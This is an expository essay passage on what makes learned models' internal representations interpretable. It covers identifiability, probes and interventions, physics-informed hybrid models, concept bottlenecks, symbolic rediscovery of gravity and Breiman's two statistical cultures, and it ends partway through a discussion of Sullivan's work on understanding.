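# What makes a learned model's internal representation interpretable: mechanistic and empirical explanations

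## What it means to interpret a representation

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers. People choose its general form, and a training procedure tunes the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by adjustable weights, sums the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the results on. Large networks have billions of weights, and anyone with a copy can inspect them all, but doing so rarely explains why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to supply that explanation. Physicists, philosophers and computer scientists all work on it, and they disagree about what would count as success.

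A model's *representation* is the set of internal quantities it computes from an input to produce its output. Suppose a network receives a ten-second recording of a block bobbing on a spring and predicts the block's position one second later. To do this, it computes a few hundred intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with each recording, while its weights stay fixed after training. One activation might rise and fall with the block's speed, while another might not track anything we have a word for. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), neuroscientists often use "representation" more narrowly, for states of a neural system that carry information about outside objects or events. The wider sense is a safer starting point because it doesn't assume that a given number carries information about anything.

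A *feature* is one unit of a representation that somebody takes to stand for something. The unit may be a single neuron (one of the values in a layer), a direction (a fixed weighted mixture of many neurons), or a named parameter. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the thing stood for, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal unit the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. If "feature" means only the vehicle, its content still has to be tested, because a researcher can be right about which neurons matter but badly wrong about what they stand for.

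*Parameterisation* is the choice of quantities and equations in which someone writes a model. A physicist would write the spring as

m x'' + c x' + k x = 0

where x is the block's distance from its resting point, x' its velocity, x'' its acceleration, m its mass, c the strength of the damping and k the stiffness of the spring. Gavin (2020), in *Dynamics of Simple Oscillators (single degree of freedom systems)*, also writes the system a second way, using the mass, the natural frequency ωₙ = √(k/m) and the damping ratio ζ = c/(2√(mk)). Both versions predict exactly the same motion. Someone who has to buy a spring will want k, and someone worried about resonance will want ωₙ. A hybrid model, which joins equations from science to a neural network, could have the network compute m, c and k from the recording and feed them into the first equation. Its features would then have names from the start,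 and it would remain to find out whether the names were right.

### Mechanism of the domain, mechanism of the network

A *mechanistic explanation* identifies the parts that produce a result and the causal steps among them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the example of a mechanical clock, whose mechanism you can watch by opening the case. An *empirical explanation* describes regularities in data without saying what produces them, as when a harbour master predicts high water from decades of records without referring to the moon. Such explanations can predict very well. But on the account that Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of science, they don't show how to change a phenomenon, whereas knowing the components and activities behind it shows where to intervene. The line between the two kinds of explanation is not sharp, since many accounts of mechanisms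 have gaps. Neuroscientists call these incomplete accounts mechanistic sketches.

"Mechanistic" is also ambiguous when applied to a trained model, because it can refer to either of two mechanisms. The *mechanism of the domain* is the causal process in the world that generated the data, here a spring pulling on a block. The *mechanism of the network* is the causal steps by which the network computes its output. A person can understand either mechanism without understanding the other.

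In physics, people often understand the domain but not the network. Cosmologists have slow simulations and equation-solvers built on established physics, and they train networks to reproduce the results with much less computation. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call these networks surrogates and accept that a surrogate may be a black box so long as its predictions match. A user who wants to know why the output shifts when a physical input shifts can consult the original equations, though how the network's layers arrive at the same number may remain unknown. That explanation comes from the simulation, and it applies to the surrogate only over the range where someone has checked that the two match.

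The opposite case comes from language models, which predict the next piece of text. Given "ABABA", such a model will tend to predict "B". *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes the parts responsible, which researchers call induction heads. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier positions in the text. Some heads search for a previous occurrence of "A", and others attend to whatever followed it, which was "B". This account explains causally how the network computes its prediction, but not why the sequence alternates. The letters might record a rhyme scheme or a shift rota, and the induction heads would work the same way in either case, so even a complete understanding of them would teach us nothing about rhyme schemes or rotas.

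Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls the two aims model-directed and world-directed interpretation. Model-directed interpretation explains how the model reaches its outputs and how it would behave under perturbation. World-directed interpretation uses the model's internals to learn about the system that the data describe. Duede argues that readers move from the first to the second without noticing. In one of his examples, a network predicts the formation enthalpy of materials (the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements). Its developers found in the activations that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers seemed to respond to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential domain knowledge. Duede objects that this assumes what they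 needed to show. He argues that each layer is a mathematical transformation of the one before it, and that finding a chemically meaningful pattern in the activations does not establish that the network represents chemistry.

Duede concludes that the inputs and outputs of a deep network have clear meanings in terms of the world, but that nobody has good general grounds for assigning such meanings to the units in between. He grants that opacity does not prove the meanings are absent, so a good enough experiment on a particular network could still establish them.

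### Interpretability and explainability

Many authors, including Williams and colleagues, use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but Gambhir and colleagues separate the two. They use *interpretability* for a model's structure, meaning whether a person can understand, or at least approximate, its inner workings and how it reaches its output. They use *explainability* for its scientific content, meaning whether a person who has interpreted some part of the model can connect that part with existing knowledge of the domain.

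Two formulas from physics show the difference. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two bodies as G m₁m₂/r², with a single constant G to fit. The law is simple enough that a physicist can derive closed orbits from its form without knowing the value of G. Gambhir and colleagues count it as both interpretable and explainable. They contrast it with the density profile of dark-matter haloes, the clumps of unseen matter in which galaxies sit. Cosmologists describe how density falls with distance from the centre by fitting simple curves to simulations. In a common version, the density falls roughly as 1/r near the centre and as 1/r³ far out, with one parameter for the radius where the slope changes and another for the overall density. It is easy to see what each parameter does to the curve, but according to Gambhir and colleagues, cosmologists cannot explain where this shape comes from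 or why it fits so many haloes. The halo formula is a legible empirical explanation. The cosmologists who devised it knew the underlying physics in full, because they had programmed gravity into the simulations themselves, but knowing how the particles interact did not explain the pattern at the level of haloes.

Interpretability trades off against *expressivity*, the range of functions a model can approximate. One model is more expressive than another if it can approximate every function the other can, and others too. A two-parameter curve is easy to understand but can take very few shapes. A large network can approximate almost any function, but its workings are too complex for anyone to hold in mind. Explainability trades off against *adaptability*, the range of datasets a model can fit by adjusting its free parameters. Gambhir and colleagues describe two extremes. The first is a look-up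 table, which fits any data by storing it but teaches us nothing general. The second is a hypothetical complete physical theory with no free parameters, which would explain everything in this universe but could not fit data from any other. Real models lie between these extremes, and those that build in physical principles fail where the principles are false.

These definitions are useful, with two reservations. The first is that explainability depends on what people already know. Gambhir and colleagues imagine software that searches for formulas and returns, from gravitational data, Newton's potential plus a small extra term in 1/r³. A physicist working before general relativity would have had to decide whether the term was an artefact of the search, a reason to distrust the model or a sign that Newton's theory was incomplete. A physicist today would recognise the same term as a correction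 of the kind that Einstein's theory predicts. The second reservation is that their "interpretability" covers more than knowledge of the network's mechanism. They hold that a model must be interpretable to some degree before anyone can explain it. To include black-box surrogates in that rule, they count tests of outward behaviour, such as the response to noisier inputs, as partial interpretation, so a person can interpret a network a little without having looked inside it.

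### Identifiability

A parameter's meaning can be unclear even outside neural networks and even when the parameter has a physical name, as the spring example shows. *Identifiability* concerns whether the available evidence fixes a quantity uniquely or only up to a stated set of alternatives.

Take a block of 1 kilogram with damping c = 0.4 and stiffness k = 4, in standard units, and a second system with m = 2, c = 0.8 and k = 8. Pull each block 10 centimetres from rest and let go. Both take about 3.2 seconds to complete a swing, and in both cases each peak is about 53% of the height of the one before. The two recordings agree at every instant. Dividing the equation by m shows why:

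x'' + (c/m) x' + (k/m) x = 0

Only the ratios c/m and k/m appear, and they are 0.4 and 4 for both systems. Every triple (m, c, k) = (s, 0.4s, 4s) with s > 0 therefore gives the same motion. These triples form an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. More precise or additional recordings of free motion would not shrink this set.

A different kind of experiment would. If someone applies a known force f(t), Gavin's version of the equation gains the term f(t)/m on its right-hand side, where the mass appears on its own. A steady pull of 0.4 newtons moves the first block's resting point by 10 centimetres and the second's by 5, because the displacement is the force divided by k. With k known, the two ratios give m and c. The force has to be known in absolute units. If the experimenter has only a dial setting proportional to the force, the same ambiguity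 remains.

*Examining the impact of forcing function inputs on structural identifiability* (Conrad, Hyman and Eisenberg, 2024) gives a general definition of identifiability for models that map parameters to an output over time. A model is globally identifiable if, for almost all parameter values and starting conditions, no other parameter set gives the same output. It is locally identifiable if this holds within a small neighbourhood of the parameter values, although sets further away may give the same output. Both are forms of *structural* identifiability, which assumes perfect measurements. *Practical* identifiability concerns whether the parameters can be determined from noisy and incomplete data, and it requires structural identifiability. For instance, a recording of half a swing might leave c/m very uncertain even though a perfect recording would determine it.

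Their small worked example has a bearing on names in particular. A substance passes from one compartment to a second at rate k₂₁ and leaves the second at rate k₀₂, and the experimenter measures only the amount in the second. Eliminating the unmeasured compartment gives an equation for the measured amount y:

y'' + (k₀₂ + k₂₁) y' + k₀₂k₂₁ y = 0

The data determine the sum and the product of the two rates. If those are 4 and 3, the rates are 1 and 3, but the equation doesn't determine which is the rate of entry and which is the rate of exit. Knowing how much the first compartment held at the start would settle it. Conrad and colleagues show that if a known, time-varying influence scales k₂₁, the data can distinguish the two rates. They recommend looking for such influences, for example in temperature records or treatment schedules, because the usual alternative is to rewrite the model in terms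 of the combinations that the data do determine, which may mean little to a biologist.

Engineers face the spring problem when they monitor buildings through vibrations, where a drop in stiffness may mean damage. Yaoyama, Itoi and Iyama (2024) note in *Stress Resultant–Based Approach to Mass Assumption–Free Bayesian Model Updating of Frame Structures* that infinitely many combinations of mass and stiffness fit the same natural frequencies and vibration shapes. Engineers usually assume a value for the mass. But occupants, vehicles and equipment change a building's mass, and an error in the assumed value biases the estimate of stiffness and therefore the judgement about damage. The paper's method adds strain gauges, which measure how the frame deforms and so give the stiffness of its members without any assumption about mass.

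A combination of parts can be unidentifiable even when each part is identifiable on its own. In *Structural identifiability of viscoelastic mechanical systems*, Mahdi, Meshkat and Sullivant (2013) worked out the rules for networks of springs and dashpots (damping elements), which physiologists use to model artery walls. They credit the concept of identifiability to Bellman and Åström. Two springs side by side behave as one spring with the sum of their stiffnesses, so measurements at the ends determine only that sum, not the stiffness of each spring. They prove that the parameters of such a network are locally identifiable exactly when their number equals the number of free coefficients in the equation relating total force to total extension.

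Even when the data determine a parameter's value, the parameter need not correspond to one thing in the world. Gavin describes the damping term c x' as an approximation to friction, air resistance and inelastic deformation, among other processes, so even a precise measurement of c gives only a convenient summary of them. A hybrid model has both problems. If its developers train it only to predict free motion, the feature labeled "mass" can take any positive value without changing the training score, provided that the other two features scale with it.

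### Probes, interventions and faithfulness

When a network's features come without names, researchers need ways to assign meaning to them. One way is to train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a network that processes jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. To check whether the network might be using a jet's mass, a physicist trains a probe to estimate the mass from the activations in one layer. Success shows that the layer contains this information, but not that the network uses it later on. Failure may only mean that the probe was badly trained.

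To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers perform an *intervention*, deliberately changing an internal quantity to see how the output changes. They may delete a component's contribution (ablation), replace an activation with one recorded on a different input (patching) or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). If changing the supposed mass feature alters the answer as a change in mass should, that is much stronger evidence for the interpretation than a probe alone could provide. It is still evidence only about the network, because even a perfect intervention changes the network's activations and not the actual jet.

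*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. An explanation can match every output and still be unfaithful. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another uses the formula n(n+1)/2. Both give the same answer for every n, but a description of how the second works is false of the first. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, makes the same objection to methods that fit a readable formula to a network's outputs, because nothing guarantees that the formula relies on the same features as the network.

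Wetzel also shows that faithfulness depends on the question asked. He asks what quantity g(x) a neuron encodes, and he treats two functions as equivalent if an invertible, smooth transformation turns one into the other, since both then carry the same information. Networks with quite different wiring can belong to the same equivalence class. He calls this functional interpretation and distinguishes it from mechanistic interpretation, which would have to explain how the wiring computes the quantity. A functional interpretation can therefore be faithful to the information in a neuron without describing the steps that produced it.

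### The competing views

One view is that scientists who know a system's governing equations, or even just its symmetries, should build them into the model and let it learn the rest from data. Gambhir and colleagues lean towards this view when they advise modellers to guide a network through domain knowledge and deliberate design, so that the result does not depend on accidents of training.

A second approach is to learn features from data and interpret them afterwards. Its supporters expect useful features will often be ones nobody thought to name in advance. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a network's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once.

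Supporters of a third view want to recover the network's own mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires, among other conditions, that explanations in this field be causal, falsifiable and about the model itself. For a language model, this means explaining the probabilities it assigns to the next token, apart from any product built around it. A full causal account would be unmanageably long, so researchers look for simpler causal models that remain faithful to it, an approach called causal abstraction.

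The last view is that researchers should judge a description by its use. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts, and would judge each proposed breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Gambhir and colleagues ask researchers to write down beforehand what they will do with an interpretation. They suggest that researchers question whether they need one if no decision depends on it.

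## The case for building known mechanisms into a model

A modeller can decide what a quantity means before fitting anything. In the spring equation, k multiplies a displacement to give a force, so k is a stiffness whatever its fitted value. People who favour building known mechanisms into learned models want the same for neural networks. They argue that a person understands a feature when its place in a known equation or causal structure fixes its meaning before training, so that training only has to determine its value. Gambhir and colleagues call this the intrinsic route to interpretability, as opposed to post-hoc analysis of a finished model.

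The built-in structure need not cover the whole model. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely hard to interpret. But Gambhir and colleagues point out that its designers built in the biological fact that parts of a protein lying close together in space have correlated mutation histories. A biologist can use that fact to explain the predictions without following the network's arithmetic.

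### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In the best-known statement of the wider case, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urged courts and hospitals to make decisions about people using models that a person can understand directly. She describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the domain. The constraint may be physical or causal. It may also require that the output never fall as a certain input rises, or limit the model's size so that it fits in a few readable rules.

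Rudin's objection to explaining a black box afterwards is partly logical. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Unless the imitation is perfect, in which case nobody needs the original, it is wrong for some cases, and the user can't tell which. Even an imitation that closely matches the original's outputs may reach them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replied that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. The imitation therefore couldn't show whether COMPAS used race, and Rudin did not claim to know how COMPAS worked.

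Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less accurately than black boxes, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. She reports that three rules using only age and number of past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained far more by using the simple models to find and correct faults in the data.

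*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains when the trade-off should disappear. Many different models often fit a dataset about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". Noise in the outcomes enlarges the set of near-best models. A large set is likely to include a simple model, because simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely. The argument doesn't apply to problems with little noise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language.

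Other evidence is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though by a limited margin. It also describes a study of policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that making an interpretable model as accurate as an opaque one takes specialist labour, and cites particle physicists who expect interpretability to reduce performance.

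Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a way to score post-hoc explanations so that they need not be taken on trust. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input and measure how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data. A high score would still not show that the model reaches its predictions by the same steps. Their results also give Rudin some support, since a deliberately damaged explanation scored better than the intact one on several common measures of explanation quality.

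Rudin's argument supports models that people can read, but a readable model need not describe the mechanism behind the data. If many models fit equally well, readability is no reason to think that one of them shows how the data arose. Rudin agrees, and recommends separate methods for causal questions. A modeller who wants the parts of a model to correspond to parts of the world has to use knowledge from outside the dataset.

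### Equations with a learned part

Hybrid models bring in that knowledge as equations. Suppose an engineer knows that the block hangs on an ordinary spring but cannot write down the friction. The engineer can keep the known terms and give the unknown one to a small neural network η:

m x'' + k x + η(x, x') = 0

The modeler fixes the form of the equation, and training sets m, k and the weights inside η. Because η is a force term in the equation, its output is a force. A network could instead correct the final prediction of a physics model. That can also improve accuracy, but the correction doesn't correspond to any physical quantity.

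De Groote, Kikken and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Augmented Physics Models for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, built such a model of a real machine in which a motor turns a crank that pushes a slider back and forth. They included the equations for the moving links but did not specify a rotational inertia, a damping coefficient, the mass of the slider or any of the load force on it.

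To predict one time step, the model first computes the slider's position and velocity from the motor's angle and speed. A network with 32 hidden units takes those two numbers and returns a force. The equations combine this force with the motor's torque to give an acceleration, and hence the angle and speed at the next instant. Training compares these predictions with the measured values. Because the equations are differentiable, the training procedure can trace the error back through them and adjust the physical parameters and the network's weights together, without any measurement of the force.

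De Groote and colleagues had 20 recordings of 800 samples each, and repeatedly trained on 19 and tested on the one left out. When they took the trained network out of the model and plotted its output force, it closely followed the curve of a compression spring that they had attached to the slider and measured separately. The rest of the force looked like friction and depended on the direction of travel.

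They then split the network into two parts. One could depend only on position, as a spring force does, and the other on both position and velocity. Since the second part could represent any function the first could, the split had no unique solution until they added a penalty on the size of the second part. When they removed the physical spring and retrained with the penalty, the position-only part shrank towards zero. This is better evidence for calling that part the "spring force" than a good fit would be, because it changed as expected when they changed the machine.

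### Latent variables with a physical role

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses an input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs the input from them. Ordinary training optimizes only for good reconstruction, so there is no reason to expect any one latent variable to represent a physical quantity such as speed or stiffness.

One remedy is to replace the decoder with a known equation. For the block on the spring, the encoder would take in a recording and output two numbers, which the decoder would use as c/m and k/m to solve the equation of motion. The equation stays fixed, and training adjusts only the encoder to reduce the gap between the solution and the recording. The first number has to serve as the damping coefficient divided by the mass because the decoder uses it only that way. If the encoder instead output m, c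 and k separately, all three could again change by the same factor without affecting the fit.

A second remedy suits cases where nobody knows the equation but there is reason to think it is short. The modeller keeps a learned decoder and writes down a library of possible terms for the motion of a latent variable z:

z'' = a₁ z + a₂ z' + a₃ z² + a₄ sin z

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the coefficients a₁ to a₄ together. It minimises the reconstruction error, plus the mismatch between the two sides of the equation, plus a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. From video of an undamped pendulum, the model would ideally learn a latent variable that behaves like the angle and an equation with only the sine term left.

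The second remedy specifies much less of z's meaning in advance. A person chooses the kind of equation, but someone must still compare z with measurements to work out what quantity it represents. The form of the equation determines whether the scale of z is fixed. If z obeys the linear spring equation, so does 2z, which leaves the units open. A pendulum's angle obeys an equation with a plain sine term, but twice the angle does not, so the library fixes the scale.

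### Networks wired from biological pathways

Biologists have databases recording which proteins act on which genes, though they seldom have equations for a whole cell. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) used these records to build a network in which each node stands for a protein or a gene, and two nodes are connected only if a database documents a regulatory relationship between them. Training sets the strengths of the connections, and Fortelny and Bock use these strengths to calculate how important each node is.

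Their first biological test used T cells, a kind of immune cell. The network had to predict from the activity of the genes in a single cell whether someone had stimulated the cell's receptor. In the living cell, the signal travels from the receptor through signalling proteins to the genes. The network computes in the reverse of this causal order, even though every node has a biological name, because gene activity is what instruments can measure.

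The network predicted well, with a median AUC of 0.984. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen stimulated cell above a randomly chosen unstimulated one. Ordinary networks with the same number of nodes had median AUCs between 0.948 and 0.985, and the best of them had 151 times as many connections.

Naming the nodes was not enough to make their importance scores usable. In simulations with two redundant nodes, some training runs assigned the importance to one node and some to the other, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.79. Fortelny and Bock deleted hidden nodes at random during training, which brought the two scores into agreement. They also deleted inputs at random, so that strongly predictive nodes stood out from weak ones. Finally, they trained the network on artificial data in which every input was equally informative. This showed how much importance a node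 gets merely from being well connected, and they corrected the real scores for this effect.

P-NET, which Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, builds known biology into a model of prostate cancer. *The Rise of Hypothesis-Driven Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* describes a network whose inputs are mutations and other alterations in a patient's genes. Each gene connects only to the pathways it takes part in, the pathways connect to broader biological processes, and these lead to the predicted state of the disease. According to *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, the network has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways over six layers and was trained on data from 1,013 patients. After training, a separate attribution method scores each node's contribution to the prediction.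 *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, a review, credits P-NET with pointing to the gene MDM4 as a possible drug target.

It is less clear that the biology improves the predictions. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) compares pathway-based networks with randomised networks that have equally few connections, and the randomised ones did as well or better. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having few connections. The pathway design still has the advantage of providing names to interpret, which a randomised network lacks, but its accuracy can't count as evidence that those names are right.

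### Concept bottlenecks

Many images have no equation or wiring diagram behind them, but experts have names for what they see. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. For example, a model that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray might first score the image for bone spurs and joint narrowing.

The designers choose the concepts, and someone has to label every training image with them. Training then fits one stage that goes from image to concepts and another that goes from concepts to answer. The two stages can be trained separately. They can also be trained together, by minimising

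error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ is a number that the designers choose. A small λ favours accurate answers and ties the concept scores less firmly to their labels.

A doctor who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can overwrite it and see how the grade changes. This is an intervention on a named feature that nobody had to search the network to find. If the second stage is a simple weighted sum, the doctor can also read how much each concept counts. But the first stage is an ordinary network, so how it gets from the pixels to the bone spur score remains as opaque as before.

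### Recovering the law of gravitation

The best demonstration of what built-in structure can achieve is *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, in which Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) set out to recover both the law of gravity and the masses of the planets from their motions. Their data covered 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and validated on the last three. They treat the positions, which came from NASA's Horizons service, as observations. However, such positions are computed from a dynamical model fitted to observations, so the data were cleaner than telescope measurements.

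The model was a graph network, which represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as an edge. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner of this work, had already matched the parts of such a network to classical mechanics. The function computed on each edge corresponds to a force, and summing over the edges corresponds to adding forces.

Lemos and colleagues made the correspondence exact by imposing two of Newton's laws of motion. For each pair of bodies, the network computes a single interaction vector from their separation and an adjustable number for each body. It applies this vector to one body and its negative to the other, as the third law requires. It then sums the vectors acting on each body and divides by that body's adjustable number to get an acceleration, as the second law requires. The adjustable number therefore serves as the body's mass.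 Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale that left the block's mass undetermined.

The set-up did not specify how force depends on distance or mass. Training adjusted the edge function and the masses together until the predicted accelerations fitted the data. On the validation years, the squared relative error averaged about 0.2%, though simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average.

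Next came *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits given data. The search program builds formulas from permitted operations, mutates and recombines the promising ones, and scores each by the accuracy it gains for its added complexity. Lemos and colleagues applied it to 500 input–output pairs from the trained edge function, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than a hundred million candidates, the best-scoring had the form

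F = −G M₁M₂ r / r³

where the r in the numerator is the vector between the bodies and the r in the denominator is its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law. They put the formula in place of the edge network and fitted the masses again, which cut the average error to 1.6%. Simulated orbits then matched the data as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses did.

The remaining errors in the masses have a physical explanation. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others. The estimates were poor for Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and for small moons such as Phoebe. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, because the search for a simple formula had removed some of the network's errors.

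Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended on Newton's second and third laws, spherical symmetry and helpful choices of coordinates. The result doesn't show that a network without these, such as a transformer trained only to predict orbits, would arrive at the same law. It is also a rediscovery, and people who already know the answer can tell when to stop searching. Stronger evidence of usefulness comes from *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), which describes how a closely related method produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures in a detailed simulation.

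### Less data, better extrapolation, checkable parameters

Built-in knowledge should matter most where data are scarce. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* that a typical cancer study has hundreds of patients, while the genome has tens of thousands of genes. With so many inputs and so few cases, a flexible model will find patterns that are only noise. Building in known biology limits which patterns the model can find.

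*NeuralSim* (Heiden, Millard and colleagues, 2020) put small neural networks inside a physics simulator to supply the drag on a swimming robot. The combined model was trained on the first 200 time steps of ten simulated trajectories. Over 900 steps, it predicted the motion more accurately with 1,637 adjustable parameters than a purely learned sequence model did with 1,900. De Groote and colleagues likewise trained their crank model on slow movements and tested it on fast ones. Its accuracy fell, but its predictions still followed the general course of the motion.

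A newer comparison suggests that adding an equation is not enough. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) fits a simulated two-variable damped oscillator with fully learned models and with hybrids that have one of the two equations written by hand. In each case, it compares a conventional network, whose architecture was chosen mainly for fit, with a compact one chosen partly for how tightly the data determined its parameters.

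| Model | Written by hand | Trainable parameters | Error from new starting conditions, by variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, fully learned | Nothing | 1,362 | About 12% and 14% |
| Compact, fully learned | Nothing | 32 | About 4% for both |
| Conventional hybrid | One equation of two | 881 | 23.9% and 26.4% |
| Compact hybrid | One equation of two | 33 | Below 1.5% for both |

The hybrid did better than the fully learned model when both were compact, but worse when both were conventional. The comparisons are rough because the fully learned models had 1,250 measurements per variable from one experiment, while the hybrids had 500 from two. The compact and conventional versions also differed in both size and how they were fitted. Still, a correct equation evidently did not make up for a learned part that was too loosely constrained.

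The third claimed gain is that people can check a named parameter against a known or measured value. De Groote and colleagues could measure the crank with a ruler, and astronomers know the mass of Jupiter. Such checks matter because a model can fit the data well and still get a parameter wrong. In a simulated epidemic, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto's conventional hybrid matched the number of infected people to within about 1% but missed the transmission rate by 20%. Varied experiments can make parameter estimates more precise. When the same researchers fitted their compact model to a single outbreak, the widest confidence interval on any parameter was 1,757%. Observing the outbreak for longer reduced it to 474%, and using two outbreaks with different starting conditions reduced it to 17%.

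### What the designers leave out

A model built around known mechanisms can represent only what its designers included or left room for. Lemos and colleagues' network allows forces only between pairs of bodies, so it can't represent a force that exists only when three bodies are present. Their formula search couldn't use sines or exponentials, and they supplied the distance between bodies as a precomputed input. Fortelny and Bock assume that databases already record most of the relevant regulation, so an undocumented relationship gets no connection in their network, however strongly the data support it. A concept bottleneck model can't properly use a sign of disease that is missing from its list of concepts.

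Designers can give the learned part of a model more inputs or more freedom, but they then lose some control over what the model's parts mean, which was the reason for building in the structure. De Groote and colleagues warn that in more complex systems a flexible network can dominate the fit, so that many combinations of physical parameters and network weights explain the data equally well.

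## The case for learning features from data

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts, and a hybrid model needs at least part of an equation. For many subjects people have neither. No linguist can write down the quantities that determine the next word of a newspaper article, or the rule that combines them, yet language models predict that word well. People who favour learning features from data think that modellers in this position should learn the quantities through training and interpret them afterwards. Choosing them by hand would limit the model to what people already know, and one reason to study a successful model is that it may have learned something people don't know.

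### Two statistical cultures

Statisticians argued over a version of this question long before large language models existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his profession into two cultures. The first assumes that nature turns inputs into outputs by some formula, with random noise, and uses the data to estimate the formula's coefficients. The second treats nature's process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts new cases accurately. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and himself in the second.

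Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from an assumed formula describe the formula, and hold for nature only if the formula resembles nature. Statisticians seldom checked this, and their usual checks were weak. When Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, the standard tests didn't reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to judge a model by how well it predicted data it had not been fitted to.

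One of Breiman's examples uses 19 variables recorded for each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, had an error rate of 17.4%, and variables 7 and 11 stood out in its coefficients. But when he ran it with those two alone, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than guessing that everyone survives. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each patient, had an error rate of 12.3%. To find out which variables the forest depended on, Breiman shuffled the values of each one among the patients and recorded how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either of them alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. The two were highly correlated, so either could replace the other.

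A second dataset covered 345 patients with liver disorders. Breiman used the forest to measure how similar the patients were. He found that the severe cases fell into two groups, one with high scores on three blood tests and one with low scores, although the forest had not been set up to look for separate groups of severe cases.

Breiman concluded that the goal of an analysis is "not interpretability, but accurate information", which a complicated model can also supply. The hepatitis example shows that a readable formula can mislead people about which inputs matter. It doesn't show that variables 12 and 17 cause death, and doctors had already chosen to measure both. Breiman didn't object to expert knowledge, and he used it in an earlier project on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds. He wrote 1,500 yes–no questions based on what was known about chlorine's traces in mass spectra, and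 a decision tree built from them was 95% accurate.

### Understanding through an opaque model

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She disputes the view, held by many philosophers of science, that simple models give more understanding than complex ones.

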